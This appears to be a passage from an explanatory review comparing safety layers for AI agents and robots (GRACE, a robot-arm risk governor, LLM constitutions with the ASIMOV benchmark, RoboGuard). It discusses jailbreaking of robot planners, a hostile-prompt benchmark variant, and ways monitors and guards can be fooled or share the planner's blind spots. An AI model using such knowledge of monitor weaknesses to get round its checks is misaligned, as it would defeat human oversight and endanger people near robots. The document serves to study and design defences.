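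A separate layer is attractive in these conditions because a proof about it does not depend on how the planner arrives at its proposals.

### The flattening problem

Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, trace the difficulty to the structure of most AI agents. At each step t, an agent updates its internal state b from a new observation o, and a single function π then chooses its action a:

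bₜ = u(bₜ₋₁, oₜ)

aₜ = π(bₜ)

The function π has to settle both what would achieve the goal and what would be right. Jahn and colleagues call this the "flattening problem" and list four symptoms:

- Opacity: nobody can get at the grounds for a decision, especially if π is a neural network.
- Brittleness: norms that π contains only implicitly tend to fail in unfamiliar situations.
- Lack of contestability: people whom a decision affects have no explicit rule to challenge or revise.
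- Difficulty of verification: engineers have to check the entire policy, because it has no separable parts.

Their remedy is GRACE (Governor for Reason-Aligned ContainmEnt), a design that can enclose almost any AI agent. It replaces π with three modules:

Φ = MoralModule(o)

a′ = DecisionMakingModule(Φ, o)

a = Guard(a′, Φ, o)

The Moral Module applies explicit rules to the situation and derives Φ, the set of permitted types of action, such as "report a risk of harm". The Decision-Making Module contains the learned model, which proposes a concrete action a′, such as dialling a number. The Guard allows a′ only if it fits at least one permitted type. Otherwise it blocks the action, and may request another or propose one itself. Because the learned model receives Φ before it chooses, it can plan within the rules instead of having its actions blocked afterwards.

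The rules follow the philosopher John Horty's account of reasons as prioritised defaults. A default has the form

P(X) → φ(X)

Under a default rule, if fact P holds of X, that is a reason for an action of type φ unless a stronger reason defeats it. A priority order ranks these rules by strength, but it need not rank every pair.

Programmers do not have to get all the rules right in advance, because an outside Moral Advisor (a user, an overseer or a committee of experts) watches what the agent does and objects to mistakes. In each objection, the advisor identifies the wrong action, the type of action the advisor expected, and the reason for it. If the fault lay in the rules, the Moral Module adds the missing default and ranks it above every default that applied in that case.

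### The therapy assistant

Jahn and colleagues illustrate GRACE with TherapAI, an imaginary therapist built on a language model. It starts with two defaults, to protect private data and to follow the patient's explicit wishes, and the patient's wishes take priority when they conflict.

A patient writes that they are going to the park and will hurt themselves. The patient's location is private, so the only permitted type of action is to protect it. The assistant cannot alert the emergency services effectively without revealing the location, so it does nothing. The Guard finds no breach of privacy and approves the decision.

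All three modules have worked as designed, but the patient is in danger. The Moral Advisor objects that the assistant should have reported a foreseeable harm. The Moral Module adds reporting foreseeable harm as a third default and ranks it above data protection. It does not rank the new default against the patient's wishes, because the patient has not expressed any.

The patient's next message repeats the plan and asks the assistant not to intervene.

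| Situation | Defaults that apply | Permitted types of action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First message, original rules | Protect data | Protect the location | The assistant does nothing |
| First message, corrected rules | Protect data; report harm | Report the harm | The assistant has to report |
| Second message, corrected rules | Protect data; report harm; follow wishes | Report the harm, or follow the wish | The learned model decides |

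Jahn and colleagues treat the last row as a sensible use of the learned model, which can estimate how real the danger is and whether an intervention would succeed. In their example, the model decides to call for help, and the Guard checks that the number belongs to an emergency service. But the Guard would also have approved doing nothing, so on the most serious choice in the example, GRACE gives no more assurance than the learned model alone.

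The advisor could correct this too, by ranking the duty to report above the patient's wishes. But that ranking would apply to every foreseeable harm, so the assistant would also have to report a patient who plans to get drunk at a party and asks it to tell nobody. If the advisor objects to that report, the resulting ranking contradicts the first one, and someone has to write narrower rules.

The example also has a smaller gap. In the last row, the duty to report defeats data protection, so protecting the location is no longer in the permitted set, even if the assistant decides not to report. An action passes if it fits any one permitted type, so telling the patient's employer about the trip to the park could pass as following the wish not to intervene. Engineers can find gaps like this by analysing the rules, which they could not do if the same norms were spread through a neural network.

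Lisa Dargasz, one of GRACE's designers, has published two proof-of-concept programs, one for reinforcement learning and one for language models. The team is still developing the full framework as open-source software. The team has yet to work out how to express types of action in temporal logic and automatically generate the Guard's monitor from them. In some settings, this would make the Guard a shield. The team also plans to measure how much the moral guidance reduces performance and adds computing time, and to test whether real overseers can give useful advice.

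### A risk score for robot arms

Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut (2026), in *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control*, leave almost all of the moral judgement to a learned model. Their governor reads a written description of the robot arm's task. DistilBERT, a small language model that they trained on descriptions of acceptable and unacceptable actions, estimates the probability p that the task is unsafe. The governor then calculates a risk score:

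R = 0.6p + 0.2(1 − max(p, 1 − p)) + 0.2 Var(p, 1 − p)

The second term measures the model's uncertainty and the third measures the spread of the two probabilities. If R is below a threshold τ, the arm carries out the task. Otherwise it moves to a safe pose.

The symbolic check consists only of that comparison. The two extra terms do not refine it, because with only two labels they both depend on p, and R always rises with p. For example, R is 0.4 when p is 0.5, so stopping the arm whenever R reaches 0.4 is the same as stopping it whenever p reaches 0.5.

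The classifier judged about 73% of 2,782 descriptions correctly. It wrongly flagged 324 acceptable actions and missed 419 (about a third) of the 1,285 unacceptable ones. A conservative filter would make more false alarms than misses, so these results don't fit the designers' description of the governor as one. The designers also acknowledge overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples. The classifier's loss, a measure of error, fell from about 0.62 to below 0.05 on the training examples but rose from about 0.55 to nearly 1.75 on held-back validation examples.

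They then tried the governor on simulated robot-arm tasks that varied in hazard and in how close people stood. The governor consistently gave higher scores to descriptions of tasks that could injure someone. However, it scores only the description, so "hand over the cup" gets the same score whether the cup is empty or full of boiling water.

The paper promises formal conditions for compliance in its introduction but contains no theorem. The only guarantee available is that a score at or above τ triggers the command to move to the safe pose, which is true of any threshold and any classifier, even one that produces random scores.

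### Constitutions in ordinary language

In 2009, roboticists explained that they could not build Asimov's laws into a robot because the laws were in English. Language models have removed that obstacle. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) put a "constitution", a code of ethics in ordinary language, into a model's prompt and ask the model whether an instruction violates it.

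The researchers, at Google DeepMind, produced most of their constitutions automatically. They used one model to add hazards to photographs of homes and offices, such as a chainsaw on a table, and another to write rules to prevent the resulting accidents. A model then repeatedly looked for situations where a rule would give the wrong answer and amended the rule.

Their ASIMOV benchmark compares a model's verdicts with people's. It includes household scenes, situations drawn from hospital injury reports, and moral dilemmas. The researchers also ran a hostile version, in which they prompted the model to treat good as bad but still obey its constitution. The table shows how often Gemini 1.5 Pro's verdicts matched people's.

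| Constitution | Length in characters | Normal | Hostile | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| 32 generated rules, amended twice | 12,545 | 85.8% | 78.9% | 82.3% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

In normal use, the constitution with the best average improved on the model's own judgement by only about four percentage points. The gain was much larger in the hostile version, partly because a specific rule such as "do not leave the fenced area" can be applied without judging what is good or bad. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of the constitutions, because the model without one was asked whether an instruction was undesirable, which is a vaguer question and easier to invert.

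Sermanet and colleagues value constitutions because people can read and edit them. The constitution with the best average score is as long as a short novel, which weakens that advantage. The 32-rule version scored only two points lower and is far easier to inspect.

They also tested whether a second model, given a constitution, could check the planner's commands. In seven driving situations, they assumed that an attacker had already obtained a dangerous command from the planner, and asked the second model to judge it. The second model caught all seven commands with several of the constitutions, and five with a version of Asimov's laws. It also caught all seven with no constitution, once the researchers told it to reason step by step and warned it about jailbreaks. In this very small test, having a second model check the command mattered at least as much as the rules it was given.

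For real robots, the researchers propose a physically independent "safety brain" that would check every instruction before it reached the robot's body, but they have not built it. In a live demonstration of the constitutional check, the model objected to cutting a banana because the banana was fragile, and to cutting an egg because an egg is a living thing. The researchers regard the egg objection as a moral judgement on which people differ, not a mistake.

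Sermanet and colleagues say that no constitution can guarantee the intended outcome. Gemini 1.5 Pro is an old model by the standards of December 2026, and a newer one may agree with people more often. But a higher score would still be a measurement on a sample of questions, and nobody could use it to prove what the model will answer next.

### Rules translated into temporal logic

Ravichandran and colleagues' system, RoboGuard, also starts from rules in ordinary language, but it uses a model only to translate them. The designer supplies the rules and a list of the robot's commands before the robot starts work. As the robot moves around, RoboGuard receives its map of regions, paths, objects and people. A language model applies each rule to the map and writes the result as a formula in temporal logic. RoboGuard joins the formulas into one specification:

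φ_safe = φ₁ ∧ φ₂ ∧ … ∧ φₙ

This model never receives the user's instructions, so an attacker cannot address it directly.

The second stage, which uses no language model, turns φ_safe into an automaton, a simple machine that reads the proposed plan one command at a time. If the automaton finishes in an accepting state, the robot may follow the plan; otherwise, RoboGuard discards the plan and has the robot follow φ_safe alone. Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the result always satisfies φ_safe, whatever the planner proposed.

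Suppose one rule is "never block an emergency exit" and the map shows an exit in region 4. The model writes

□¬goto(region_4)

which means that the robot never goes to region 4. If a jailbroken planner proposes parking there, the automaton rejects the plan. But suppose the map lists the exit simply as "door" and the model writes no formula for it. The automaton then accepts the plan, the robot blocks the exit, and the theorem still holds. Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that safety depends on whether φ_safe matches what the designer understands by safety.

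The theorem also assumes that the formulas are compatible. If the model derives "stay out of the corridor" from one rule and "go to the corridor" from another, no plan can satisfy both. A program could detect this conflict before the robot moves.

The researchers tested RoboGuard in simulation and on a Jackal, a small wheeled robot, with a planner that used the language model GPT-4o. Under jailbreaking attacks, the share of unsafe plans that the robot executed fell from over 92% to below 3%, with no loss of performance on safe plans. This is the best experimental evidence for any of the four designs, because the attacks made the planner about as bad as it could be. The theorem implies that, if the software implements the algorithm correctly, every unsafe plan the robot still executed satisfied φ_safe, so the fault lay in the formulas or the map.

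Formal methods for robots always involve this kind of trade-off. In *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026) emphasise that the guarantees depend on how faithful the model is and how much computing power is available. RoboGuard's model is coarse because its formulas can refer only to the robot's commands and the things on its map. They can ban a visit to a room, but they can't ban a visit at a frightening speed unless the command includes speed.

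A vision-language-action model makes this even harder. RoboGuard's proof relies on matching each step of a plan with a term in the logic, which is possible when the planner outputs "goto(region_4)". If a planner outputs only joint movements, the automaton cannot check them until another model describes what action they carry out.

### Opacity inside the layer

The four designs divide the work between learned and symbolic parts differently.

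| Design | What a learned model decides | What engineers can prove | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE | Which permitted action to take, and probably which facts hold | Which types of action follow from the facts and rules | A worked example and two proof-of-concept programs |
| Robot-arm governor | How risky a task is | A high score triggers the safe pose | About 73% accuracy |
| Robot constitution | What the rules mean, what is happening, and the verdict | Nothing about the verdict | 84.3% average agreement with people |
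| RoboGuard | What the rules require in the current surroundings | The plan satisfies the resulting formulas | Unsafe plans cut from over 92% to below 3% under attack |

In every row, some component has to interpret an action before any rule can apply to it. GRACE's Moral Module reasons in logic, but it needs input specifying whether a patient's message reveals private data or makes a harm foreseeable. Patients can phrase such messages in many ways, so in practice a language model will probably have to recognise them.

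False inputs can mislead even a verified module, as the home robot with the faulty heat sensor showed. Inputs from a learned model are harder to check. An engineer can test a reported distance with a tape measure, but "private", "harmful" and "foreseeable" are already moral judgements, and the only test is to compare the model's answers with people's. People disagree about some of these judgements, as they do about the egg.

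The layer and the planner may also make the same mistakes. If both use similar language models, both may fail to recognise the same emergency exit, and the layer's check is then less useful than it appears. Shielding the layer's model from the user's prompts protects it from direct attack but not from a misunderstanding it shares with the planner.

Another problem arises when a supplier replaces the layer's language model, because the new model may translate the same rules differently. The proof about RoboGuard's automaton would still hold, but the robot's conduct could change. Qin and colleagues say that a robot benchmark should cover upgrades, because an updated robot can still complete its tasks while breaking rules it used to follow.

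Separation still helps here, because the layer's model has a narrower task than the planner and records its output before the robot acts. If a robot using RoboGuard blocks an exit, an investigator can read the formulas, see that none mentions region 4, and ask why. Separation therefore helps with some of the symptoms GRACE describes more than others. People gain rules they can contest, but the layer can remain brittle and partly opaque wherever a learned model interprets the scene.

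Engineers can limit the damage by giving that model less to interpret. In a hospital whose layout rarely changes, the language model could draft the formulas for each ward, and staff could review them once, approve them and freeze them. This would not work for a robot that enters unfamiliar homes, because it needs new formulas in every room.
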